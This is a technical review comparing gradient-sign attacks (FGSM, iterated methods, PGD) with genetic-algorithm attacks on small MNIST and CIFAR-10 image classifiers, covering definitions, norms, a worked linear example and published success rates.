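# Comparing gradient-sign and genetic-algorithm targeted attacks on small image classifiers

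## Targeted attacks on small image classifiers: the background

A targeted attack on an image classifier is a small change to an image that makes the classifier output a label the attacker chose beforehand. For example, the classifier might label an altered picture of a cat "truck", while a person still sees a cat. Gradient-sign attacks use the model's derivatives to decide whether to make each pixel lighter or darker. Genetic algorithms keep a small population of altered images and breed new ones from those that come closest to the chosen label. Researchers have tried both methods on the same kind of small network, but whether the success rates are comparable depends on how a few terms are defined.

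Research on attacks against machine learning is older than modern neural networks. A taxonomy of these attacks by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, separate groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently used gradients to find inputs that fool a classifier. Szegedy's group called such inputs adversarial examples, which is now the usual term.

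### The classifier and its outputs

In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an image is a list x of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The network turns x into one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into scores:

F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i) / Σ_j exp(Z(x)_j)

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The classifier's label, C(x), is the class with the highest score, which is also the class with the highest logit.

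Scores carry almost as much information as logits. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log F(x)_i − log F(x)_j = Z(x)_i − Z(x)_j, so every difference between logits can be recovered from the scores. In practice, though, scores can be very close to 0 or 1. With three classes and logits of 6, 2 and 1, the scores are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. If the first logit rises to 20, the other two scores fall below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, found that well-trained networks very often put nearly all of the score on one class, so they built their attack on the logarithms of the scores. If a score is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the logit difference is lost.

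An adversarial image x + δ is an original image x plus a perturbation δ. It must be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1, it must be close to x, and the classifier must mislabel it. Calling the label wrong assumes that a small enough change doesn't alter the image's true class, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly.

### Choosing the target

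An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x + δ) is any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = t, for one wrong label t fixed in advance. With ten classes there are nine possible targets, and reaching any of them is also an untargeted success, so targeted attacks are strictly harder for the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that resistance to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show, so a low targeted success rate makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

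The word "targeted" is also used more loosely. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) steer some of their attacks towards a chosen class but count any misclassification along the way as a success, so the success rate for those attacks is an untargeted one.

Some targets are much easier than others (a 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0, say), so the way an experimenter picks t matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner report three versions:

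- average case: t is a random label among the wrong ones;
- best case: attack all the wrong labels and report the easiest;
- worst case: attack all the wrong labels and report the hardest.

The "best" case is the one best for the attacker. Carlini and Wagner tested the single-step gradient-sign attack on their handwritten-digit network, allowing the step size to vary, and measured a success rate of 100% in the best case, 42% in the average case and 0% in the worst. On small colour photographs, the rates were 99%, 51% and 1%. Only the choice of target class differs between the three cases, so a targeted success rate is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how the target was chosen.

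A smaller problem is that the classifier gets some images wrong before anyone attacks it. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the best-case attack needs no change on the other 20% of images. In the average case, a random wrong label matches the existing mistake on one in nine of those images, so about 2% of all image-target pairs succeed without any change. Experimenters can avoid the problem by attacking only images that the classifier labels correctly.

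### Measuring the change

Researchers commonly measure the size of δ with one of three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. These norms were standard when Carlini and Wagner wrote, and they still are, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker may use.

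Which of two changes to an image is smaller can depend on the norm. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a norm of 1 in L0, L2 and L∞. Shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.3 gives an L∞ norm of only 0.3, but an L0 norm of 784 and an L2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average L2 change of 1.76 to reach a random target on digits of that size. An attack that uses its full L∞ budget can therefore have a large L2 norm, so comparing two attacks in a norm that only one of them was trying to keep small is not very useful.

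None of the three norms perfectly measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited picture of real threats. They still defend studying these attacks because the problem is well defined, and because a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

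### Access to the model

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through the model. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST classifies black-box attacks as score-based if they use the confidence scores or logits, and decision-based if they use only the final label.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the main example of a genetic-algorithm attack, is score-based in a slightly narrower sense. Its attacker receives the scores but no values from inside the network, not even the logits. Given the logarithm identity above, the lack of logits should matter little until rounding sets in, so the serious handicap is the lack of gradients.

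An attacker with white-box access can ignore the weights and run any black-box attack, such as a genetic algorithm. A classifier that withstood every white-box attack would therefore withstand every black-box one. But a gradient-sign attack is only one white-box attack, so a classifier that withstands it may still be vulnerable to black-box attacks.

### The datasets and the shared networks

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, in grey on a plain background. LeCun, Cortes and Burges scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a field of 28 by 28 (*The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 picture has almost four times as many numbers to attack as an MNIST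 digit, though it is only slightly larger.

Carlini and Wagner trained one small convolutional network for each dataset. A convolutional layer slides small filters, here 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. After each pair of convolutional layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. Two fully connected layers follow, then a softmax over ten classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
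|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour |
| Pixel values | 784 | 3,072 |
| Training and test images | 60,000 and 10,000 | 50,000 and 10,000 |
| First two convolutional layers | 32 filters each | 64 filters each |
| Next two convolutional layers | 64 filters each | 128 filters each |
| Two fully connected layers | 200 units each | 256 units each |
| Test accuracy | 99.5% | 80% |

The CIFAR-10 network was weak even for its time, when the best accuracy was 95%. It reached 98% on its training images, so it had largely memorised them. Carlini and Wagner knew this but kept the design because they wanted to test a defence on the same architecture that the defence's inventors had used.

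These two networks then became a common test bed. Chen and colleagues used the same designs for *ZOO*, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's scores. Alzantot and colleagues reused the *ZOO* models to test *GenAttack* and reported the same accuracies, 99.5% and 80%. Readers can therefore compare *GenAttack*'s results with Carlini and Wagner's gradient-sign results with some confidence that the classifiers are alike.

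The experiments differ more than the classifiers do. Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, whether or not the network classified them correctly. Alzantot and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified images at random and gave each one a random target, so theirs is an average-case result. The order of the MNIST images may also matter, because all of Carlini and Wagner's digits come from the first 5,000 test images, which LeCun and colleagues describe as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. It is unclear whether cleaner digits are harder to push to another label.

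### Why researchers use small classifiers

Researchers test targeted attacks on small image classifiers mostly because the attacks take little computing time. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs of source and target label, and Carlini and Wagner showed an attacked digit for every pair. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they had to estimate the best and worst cases from 100 sampled targets. Chen and colleagues ran all nine targets on 100 images from each small dataset, or 900 attacks per dataset, at an average of 1.6 minutes per attack on MNIST and about 4 minutes on CIFAR-10. One hard targeted attack on an ImageNet picture took them about 260 minutes. Genetic algorithms also involve chance at every step, so an experimenter will want to repeat runs, which is practical on a small network.

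Results on small classifiers may not carry over to larger models. The single-step gradient-sign attack reached a random target 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, but only 2% on ImageNet. After breaking ten methods for detecting adversarial images, Carlini and Wagner warned in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) against evaluating on MNIST alone, since its security properties appeared to differ somewhat from CIFAR's. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later skipped MNIST whenever a defence was also claimed to work on a larger dataset.

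The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) lists resistance to small norm-bounded changes among the "toy" problems that remain largely unsolved after a decade of work. Scionis and colleagues were still testing defences on CIFAR-10 in 2026.

### Two different problems

Attack papers tend to solve one of two problems, whose results are easy to confuse. In both, the perturbed input x + δ must remain a valid image.

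- Fixed budget: find any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and C(x + δ) = t.
- Smallest perturbation: among all δ with C(x + δ) = t, find the one with the smallest ‖δ‖.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families. Researchers usually report a success rate at the chosen ε for the first family and the mean or median size of the perturbations found for the second.

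The fixed-budget and smallest-perturbation problems are closely related. Let d* be the size of the smallest perturbation that takes a given image to a given target. The fixed-budget problem has a solution exactly when d* ≤ ε, so knowing d* would settle it for every budget. But d* is usually impossible to compute. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on d*, which is the size of the perturbation it found, and a failed attack gives no bound. An experimenter can also use a fixed-budget attack on the smallest-perturbation problem by rerunning it with different values of ε and keeping the smallest that works, as Carlini and Wagner did with the gradient-sign attacks.

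*GenAttack* uses a genetic algorithm with a fixed L∞ budget, set at 0.30 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 to match the average L∞ change in *ZOO*'s successful images. Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based L∞ attack, which looks for the smallest change, reached random targets with average changes of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, on networks of the same design. *GenAttack*'s budget was thus nearly twice that average on MNIST and nearly four times on CIFAR-10. Its success rates at those budgets don't show how well it would do at 0.16 or 0.013.

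### Why equal success rates can mislead

Even with the same network, norm, budget and target rule, the two kinds of attack would have different information to work with. One backward pass through the MNIST network gives a gradient-sign attack 784 derivatives, one for each pixel value, while one query gives a score-based attack ten scores, only nine of which are independent because they must add up to 1. A genetic algorithm does not try to estimate the full gradient from scores, which would take 1,568 queries on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10 if each pixel value were nudged up and then down.

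Alzantot and colleagues report a 100% success rate on MNIST both for *GenAttack* and for Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack. These results don't show whether the genetic search is very good at using the little information it gets, or whether a budget of 0.30 on MNIST is so generous that any competent attack succeeds.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. Some models have gradients that are useless to an attacker even though adversarial images exist nearby, which is called gradient masking. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, described the gradient-based attacks of the time as fast but brittle, and attacks that use only scores or labels as fairly reliable but slow. If a gradient-sign attack fails on a classifier where a genetic algorithm succeeds under the same budget, the problem is probably the gradients or how the attack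 used them, since the genetic algorithm has shown that adversarial images exist.

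## The fast gradient sign method: one step from one gradient

The simplest gradient-sign attack computes one gradient and takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They wanted a quick way to make adversarial images in bulk for training networks, and evidence for their theory that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. FGSM is still a standard fast attack. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) try to make it faster by predicting the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass.

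### Deriving the step

The attack needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives a low score to a particular label. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log F(x)_y, which is 0 when label y has a score of 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. In an untargeted attack, y is the correct label, and the attacker tries to make L(x + δ, y) as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

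The exact loss is a complicated function of δ, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replace it with a linear approximation around the original image. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each δ_i without thinking about the others. The product g_i δ_i can be at most ε|g_i|, and it reaches that value when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best perturbation for the linear approximation is therefore

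δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted increase in the loss is ε Σ_i |g_i|, or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The sign function is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. It appears in the formula only because of the choice of norm. With an L2 budget, the best step would be proportional to g itself, so pixels with large derivatives would move further.

The sign step changes each pixel only slightly, but the effects add up. If a linear function has n weights with an average size of m, the step changes its output by εmn. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a step of ε = 0.25 changes the output by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. If all the weights have size m, moving each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random typically changes the output by only 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m, because most of the effects cancel.

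For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. With all ten digits and the same budget, FGSM produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but this budget isn't on the usual scale from 0 to 1 because the pixel values had been preprocessed. All of these attacks were untargeted.

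### Aiming at a target

To reach a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct label:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls this the one-step target class method. The target label t is chosen at random or is the label the network scores lowest. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the method as one step of gradient descent to minimise the loss for t, with the image constrained to stay within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range.

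The formula can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, so the attacker then clips every value to that range. Clipping reduces the gain, but the result is still optimal for the linear approximation because each pixel moves as far as allowed in the useful direction. MNIST images are almost black and white, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, so most of their pixels have room to move in only one direction.

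The gradient for a target can be written in terms of the logits:

∇L(x, t) = Σ_{j≠t} F(x)_j (∇Z(x)_j − ∇Z(x)_t)

Each class j other than the target t contributes to the gradient in proportion to its current score. Before the attack, the source class (the image's original label) usually has nearly all of the score, so the step is aimed mostly at closing the gap between source and target. A third class hardly affects the step's direction, even if the step raises that class above both of them.

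This problem can arise only when there are more than two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a single perturbation then usually cannot align with the weights of every class.

### A linear example in which the step always misses

This example uses an image with four mid-grey pixels, each with the value 0.5, and a classifier whose logits are exactly linear. The weights below show how much each logit changes when a pixel rises by 1.

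| Class | Starting logit | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Target | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third class | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The starting scores are about 0.844 for the source, 0.042 for the target and 0.114 for the third class. With these scores, the gradient formula gives target-loss derivatives of −5.94, −0.47, −2.95 and −2.95 for the four pixels. All four are negative, so FGSM raises every pixel.

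Pixel 2 causes the problem because raising it closes the gap between source and target at a rate of 1.5, but increases the third class's lead over the target at a rate of 7. Weighted by the starting scores, the benefit is 0.844 × 1.5 = 1.27 and the harm is 0.114 × 7 = 0.80. Since the benefit is larger, FGSM raises pixel 2, even though this lowers the target's own logit.

After a step of size ε, the logits are:

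- source: 3 − 10ε
- target: 4ε − ε + ε + ε = 5ε
- third class: 1 + 6ε + ε + ε = 1 + 8ε

The third class is ahead of the target by 1 + 3ε, so the targeted attack fails at every budget. The untargeted attack succeeds when ε > 1/9, because 1 + 8ε is then greater than 3 − 10ε.

A targeted adversarial image does exist within a reasonable budget. At ε = 0.3, the attacker only has to lower pixel 2 instead of raising it:

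| Perturbation at ε = 0.3 | Source logit | Target logit | Third-class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all four pixels (FGSM) | 0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Lower pixel 2, raise the others | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.2 |

FGSM goes wrong here because it weights the classes by their scores at the original image, and those scores change during the step. By the end of the step, the third class has 85% of the score, and a new gradient computed there would point towards lowering pixel 2. Iterated attacks can recover because they recompute the gradient as they go. Clipping isn't a factor, since all the pixel values stay between 0.2 and 0.8, and neither is curvature in the logits, which change linearly with the pixel values.

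Always moving every pixel by the full ε also limits the method. The attack can succeed at budgets just above 0.224 if it raises three pixels fully and lowers pixel 2 by only about 0.015. If every pixel moves by the full ε, the smallest budget that works is just above 0.25.

In *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, Dou, Osher and Wang (2018) studied both kinds of step on a linear softmax classifier. They proved that the untargeted step never lowers the loss for the correct label, however large ε is, but that the targeted step is guaranteed not to raise the loss for the target label only if ε is below a certain bound.

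The difference arises because a linear classifier's cross-entropy is convex, so its slope never decreases along a straight line. An untargeted step that starts by increasing the loss will keep increasing it, but a targeted step can pass the lowest point and start to increase the loss it was meant to reduce. In the four-pixel example, the bound is about 0.02, which is very cautious because the target loss falls until ε is about 0.20, where the target's score peaks at 14%.

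Dou and colleagues say their result shows that, in a suitable regime, targeted FGSM can move any image into any class. Their theorems prove only that the loss for the target class doesn't rise. In the four-pixel example, that loss falls, but the classifier still doesn't choose the target class.

These weights were chosen to make FGSM fail. In *Fooling Neural Networks using Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Ramé (2018) got a linear classifier trained on MNIST to label a picture of a 6 as each of the other nine digits, using a single gradient step for each and trying step sizes in powers of two. The classifier's confidence in the new labels ranged from 47% to 97%. Neither example shows how often one step misses on real images, which has to be measured.

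### Carlini and Wagner's test

Carlini and Wagner made the most useful measurement for small classifiers when they reimplemented FGSM as a baseline for their own attacks. They tested it on their two small networks with the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, and the success rates given earlier come from this test. For each image and target, they searched for the smallest ε at which the step produced the target label. They counted the attack as a success if any ε worked, however large.

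| Target | MNIST success | MNIST mean ε | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of the nine | 100% | 0.22 | 99% | 0.015 |
| Random | 42% | 0.26 | 51% | 0.029 |
| Hardest of the nine | 0% | none | 1% | 0.34 |

The means cover successful attacks only, so they leave out the pairs that FGSM found hardest.

The hardest-target rate is the share of images for which the attack can reach all nine targets. On MNIST, FGSM could reach at least one target for every image, but never all nine. Its random-target rate of 42% on MNIST corresponds to an average of about 3.8 reachable targets per image, and its 51% rate on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 4.6.

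The search put no limit on ε, so a small budget can't explain the failures. But the signs come from the gradient at the original image and don't depend on ε, so for each target the search only tried points along one line, which bends where pixels reach 0 or 1. If that line never enters the region classified as the target, no value of ε works. Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack reached the target for every pair on the same networks, so targeted adversarial images did exist.

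Because the search chose ε separately for each image, 42% is also the most that any fixed ε could achieve. Using ε = 0.3 for every MNIST image would probably do worse, because a step that reaches the target class at 0.2 may overshoot it at 0.3. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports that targeted FGSM worked on MNIST only with the right amount of perturbation, and that an amount that worked for one image could fail for another of the same class.

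Bezirganyan and Sergoyan (2022), in *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, used the same ε for all images and reported the best value. Their classifier was a ResNet-18, a deeper network with 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At its best, FGSM reached the target in 55% of attacks and caused some misclassification in 91%. The targeted success rate did not rise steadily with ε, which Bezirganyan and Sergoyan attributed to the single step overshooting the target class.

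The 55% probably overstates FGSM's success slightly. Their strongest attacks reached the "target" 100% of the time but caused misclassification only 90% of the time, which is possible only if one target in ten was the image's correct label. If FGSM reached all of those correct-label targets, its success rate on wrong labels was about 50%, almost the same as Carlini and Wagner's 51%. The agreement is partly luck, because the networks and the rules for choosing ε differed, but both experiments suggest that one step reaches a random CIFAR-10 target about half the time.

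On larger datasets, a single step towards a distant class often removes the original label but rarely produces the target label, and the gap between the two is much wider than on smaller datasets. Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the least likely label on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 27.2%. On a network of the same design, Carlini and Wagner's single step had the 2% success rate on random targets mentioned earlier, and it never reached the hardest targets.

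### Curvature

Interference from a third class can defeat FGSM even when the logits are linear. In a real network the logits are also nonlinear. The networks of Carlini and Wagner use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and max-pooling units, which perform the pooling step described earlier. Such a network is made of many linear pieces. The gradients of the logits are constant within each piece, but when the step switches a unit on or off, the image enters another piece with different gradients.

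Dou and colleagues extend their theorems to ReLU networks by making ε so small that no unit switches, but ordinary budgets are larger. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) measured the switching on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, much like Carlini and Wagner's. An FGSM step of 8/255 (about 0.03) switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) likewise finds that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many linear pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The paper presents this as a refutation of Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that the network is linear near the image.

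That conclusion seems too strong. A curve made of many short straight pieces can still be almost straight overall. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the line from each original image to an adversarial one found by their own method, and its correlation with a straight line was above 0.9 on both datasets. A roughly linear logit would explain why one step works as often as it does. The remaining curvature matters most for difficult targets, which need a longer step, because the gradient can change more along the way.

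Some training methods produce much stronger curvature. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained on FGSM images as a defence. Sometimes, during training, accuracy against an attack with many small steps suddenly drops to nearly 0%, while accuracy against FGSM rises, occasionally above the accuracy on unaltered images. In one such network, trained with ε = 8/255, FGSM worked well at 2/255 but badly at 6/255, because the loss surface had bent around the points where the training steps landed. These results come from untargeted attacks on specially trained networks, so they show how badly a single step can fail because of curvature, but not how often this happens on an ordinary classifier.

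### Vanishing gradients

FGSM can also fail when the softmax function saturates, giving one class nearly all of the score. In an untargeted attack, the correct label y replaces t in the gradient formula above. Every term then contains the score of an incorrect class, so the whole gradient shrinks as the classifier's confidence in y increases. Rounding can then change the signs of the derivatives, which FGSM relies on. Without rounding, a small gradient would do no harm, since a derivative of 0.000001 has the same sign as a derivative of 10.

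In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the loss rounds to zero once the correct class's logit is about 17 ahead of the others. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that standard code then also returns zero for the derivative with respect to that logit, while the derivatives for the other classes stay nonzero. FGSM still changes the image, but it ignores the effect on the correct class. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the derivatives for the other classes also become zero at a gap of about 103. All the signs are then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a gap of about 17.

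Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found that when they trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss, many gradients far from the decision boundary came out as zero, and FGSM became much less effective there. Lee and Chandrakasan found losses below 10⁻⁸ on many of the CIFAR-10 images that had survived FGSM. They retried the surviving images using the targeted formula, with the second most likely label as the target, but still counted any wrong label as a success. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 19.5% to 10.8%. Retrying with smoothed versions of the ReLU and max-pooling units only lowered it to 18.4%, so on this network rounding was a bigger problem than the joins between linear pieces.

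The same experiment suggests that saturation should affect targeted FGSM less. In the gradient of the loss for a target class, the source class's term is multiplied by the source class's score, which is close to 1 when the classifier is confident. The gradient therefore stays large if the code computes the loss accurately.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless report tiny gradients near the original image for an objective they define using the target's cross-entropy. The gradients average 2⁻²⁰ there, compared with 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image. They say this is because the gradient behaves like the target's score. That would be true of the gradient of the score itself, which is multiplied by F(x)_t, but it doesn't follow from the cross-entropy formula. They also found that FGSM's gradients were almost always zero on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that inflates the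 logits.

Whether saturation blocks a targeted step depends on the loss and on how the code computes it. Code that computes the target's score and then takes its logarithm cannot recover a usable gradient if the score has rounded to zero. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this problem. Counting the derivatives that are exactly zero is a quick way to check for saturation before attributing a failed attack to the classifier's robustness.

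## Iterated gradient-sign attacks: many small steps

An iterated gradient-sign attack takes many small steps instead of one large one and recomputes the gradient before each step. Each step requires another backward pass, but the attack can reverse a pixel's direction when the scores change, which FGSM could not do in the four-pixel example.

### The update

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts at the original image, x_0 = x, and in its targeted form the update is

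x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k − α · sign(∇L(x_k, t)))

One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the target's loss at the current image x_k, not at the original image.
2. Keep only the sign of each derivative.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project onto the budget: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest value that is allowed.
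5. Clip every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1.

The last two operations treat each pixel separately, and Kurakin and colleagues combine them in a single formula. They targeted the label that the network scored lowest, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

The projection has to limit the total change, not the change in one step. Carlini and Wagner print a version of the formula that clips each step, which would never limit anything when α is smaller than ε. Their text describes clipping the result, so this is probably a slip in the notation, but anyone who copies the formula as printed will get an attack that doesn't keep the total change within ε.

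Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified the same update as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to optimise under a constraint. Their attack starts at a random point within ε of the image, and the attacker can restart it from other random points. An image counts as broken if any run succeeds, so restarts can raise the success rate but never lower it. Some papers also use the name PGD for attacks that start at the original image.

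### The four-pixel example again

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.3, the iterated attack succeeds on the example where FGSM failed at every budget. The last column gives the derivative of the target's loss with respect to pixel 2. The attack raises the pixel if the derivative is negative and lowers it if it is positive.

| After step | Change to pixels 1, 3 and 4 | Change to pixel 2 | Source logit | Target logit | Third-class logit | Derivative for pixel 2 |
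|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 1.40 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.63 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 1.75 | 1.30 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.60 | +0.52 |

The first step is a small FGSM step, and it raises pixel 2, which is the same mistake as before. The derivative then changes sign, so the attack lowers pixel 2 from the second step on. At step five the target has the highest logit, and the largest change to any pixel is 0.25.

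The reversal comes from the change in scores, since the classifier's weights stay fixed. In the gradient formula, pixel 2's derivative is 7 times the third class's score minus 1.5 times the source's score, so it turns positive once the third class has more than about 21% of the source's score. That ratio is 14% at the original image (0.114 to 0.844) and 33% after one step (0.231 to 0.695).

### Results on the two small networks

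Carlini and Wagner ran the iterated attack on the same 1,000 images per dataset as FGSM. For each image and target, they again searched for the smallest ε that worked, with α fixed at 1/256.

| Target | MNIST success | MNIST mean ε | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of the nine | 100% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.0078 |
| Random | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.014 |
| Hardest of the nine | 100% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.023 |

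The iterated attack never failed, while FGSM missed about half of the random targets and nearly all of the hardest ones. The means understate the improvement because FGSM's 0.26 for random MNIST targets excludes the pairs it failed on, while the iterated attack's 0.19 includes them. On ImageNet, the iterated attack reached 99% of random targets and FGSM reached 2%.

The iterated attack also came close to Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack, whose means for random targets were 0.16 and 0.013. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, it did slightly better than theirs, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. A more sophisticated gradient-based attack therefore has little room to improve on these results on undefended small networks.

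These success rates have no limit on ε, and the mean ε values don't show how many pairs the attack would solve at a fixed limit. The mean for the hardest MNIST targets is 0.26, but some images could need more than 0.30.

The step size of 1/256 affects the two datasets differently. On MNIST, a pixel needs at least 49 steps to move by 0.19, so the attack has many chances to correct itself. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.014 takes only four steps and a change of 0.0078 takes two. Smaller steps might have lowered the CIFAR-10 means a little.

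### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The step size α matters mainly relative to ε and the number of steps. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, no pixel starting at its original value can reach the edge of the budget. If the product is exactly ε, such a pixel can reach the edge only by moving in the same direction at every step. A pixel that starts at one edge must travel 2ε to reach the other.

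Published step sizes differ a good deal. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, a rule of thumb meant to reach the edge of the ε-ball while keeping computation manageable. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) divides ε equally among the steps. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a step size with which PGD can reach the edge from any starting point in k/2.5 of its k steps. The centre is the furthest point from the edge, at a distance of ε, so the step size α is 2.5ε/k.

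| Setting | ε | Step size α | Steps | Total possible movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | ε | ε/T | T | 1ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues, at ε = 16/255 | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* | ε | 2.5ε/k | k = 20 (MNIST) or 10 (CIFAR-10) | 2.5ε |
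| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strongest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |

If the four-pixel attack stopped after six steps, its total movement would be exactly ε. Pixel 2 would then be at −0.20, because one step moved it up and another moved it back. The low total for MNIST in the table probably does little harm, since most MNIST pixels can move in only one direction, which gives them a range of about ε instead of 2ε.

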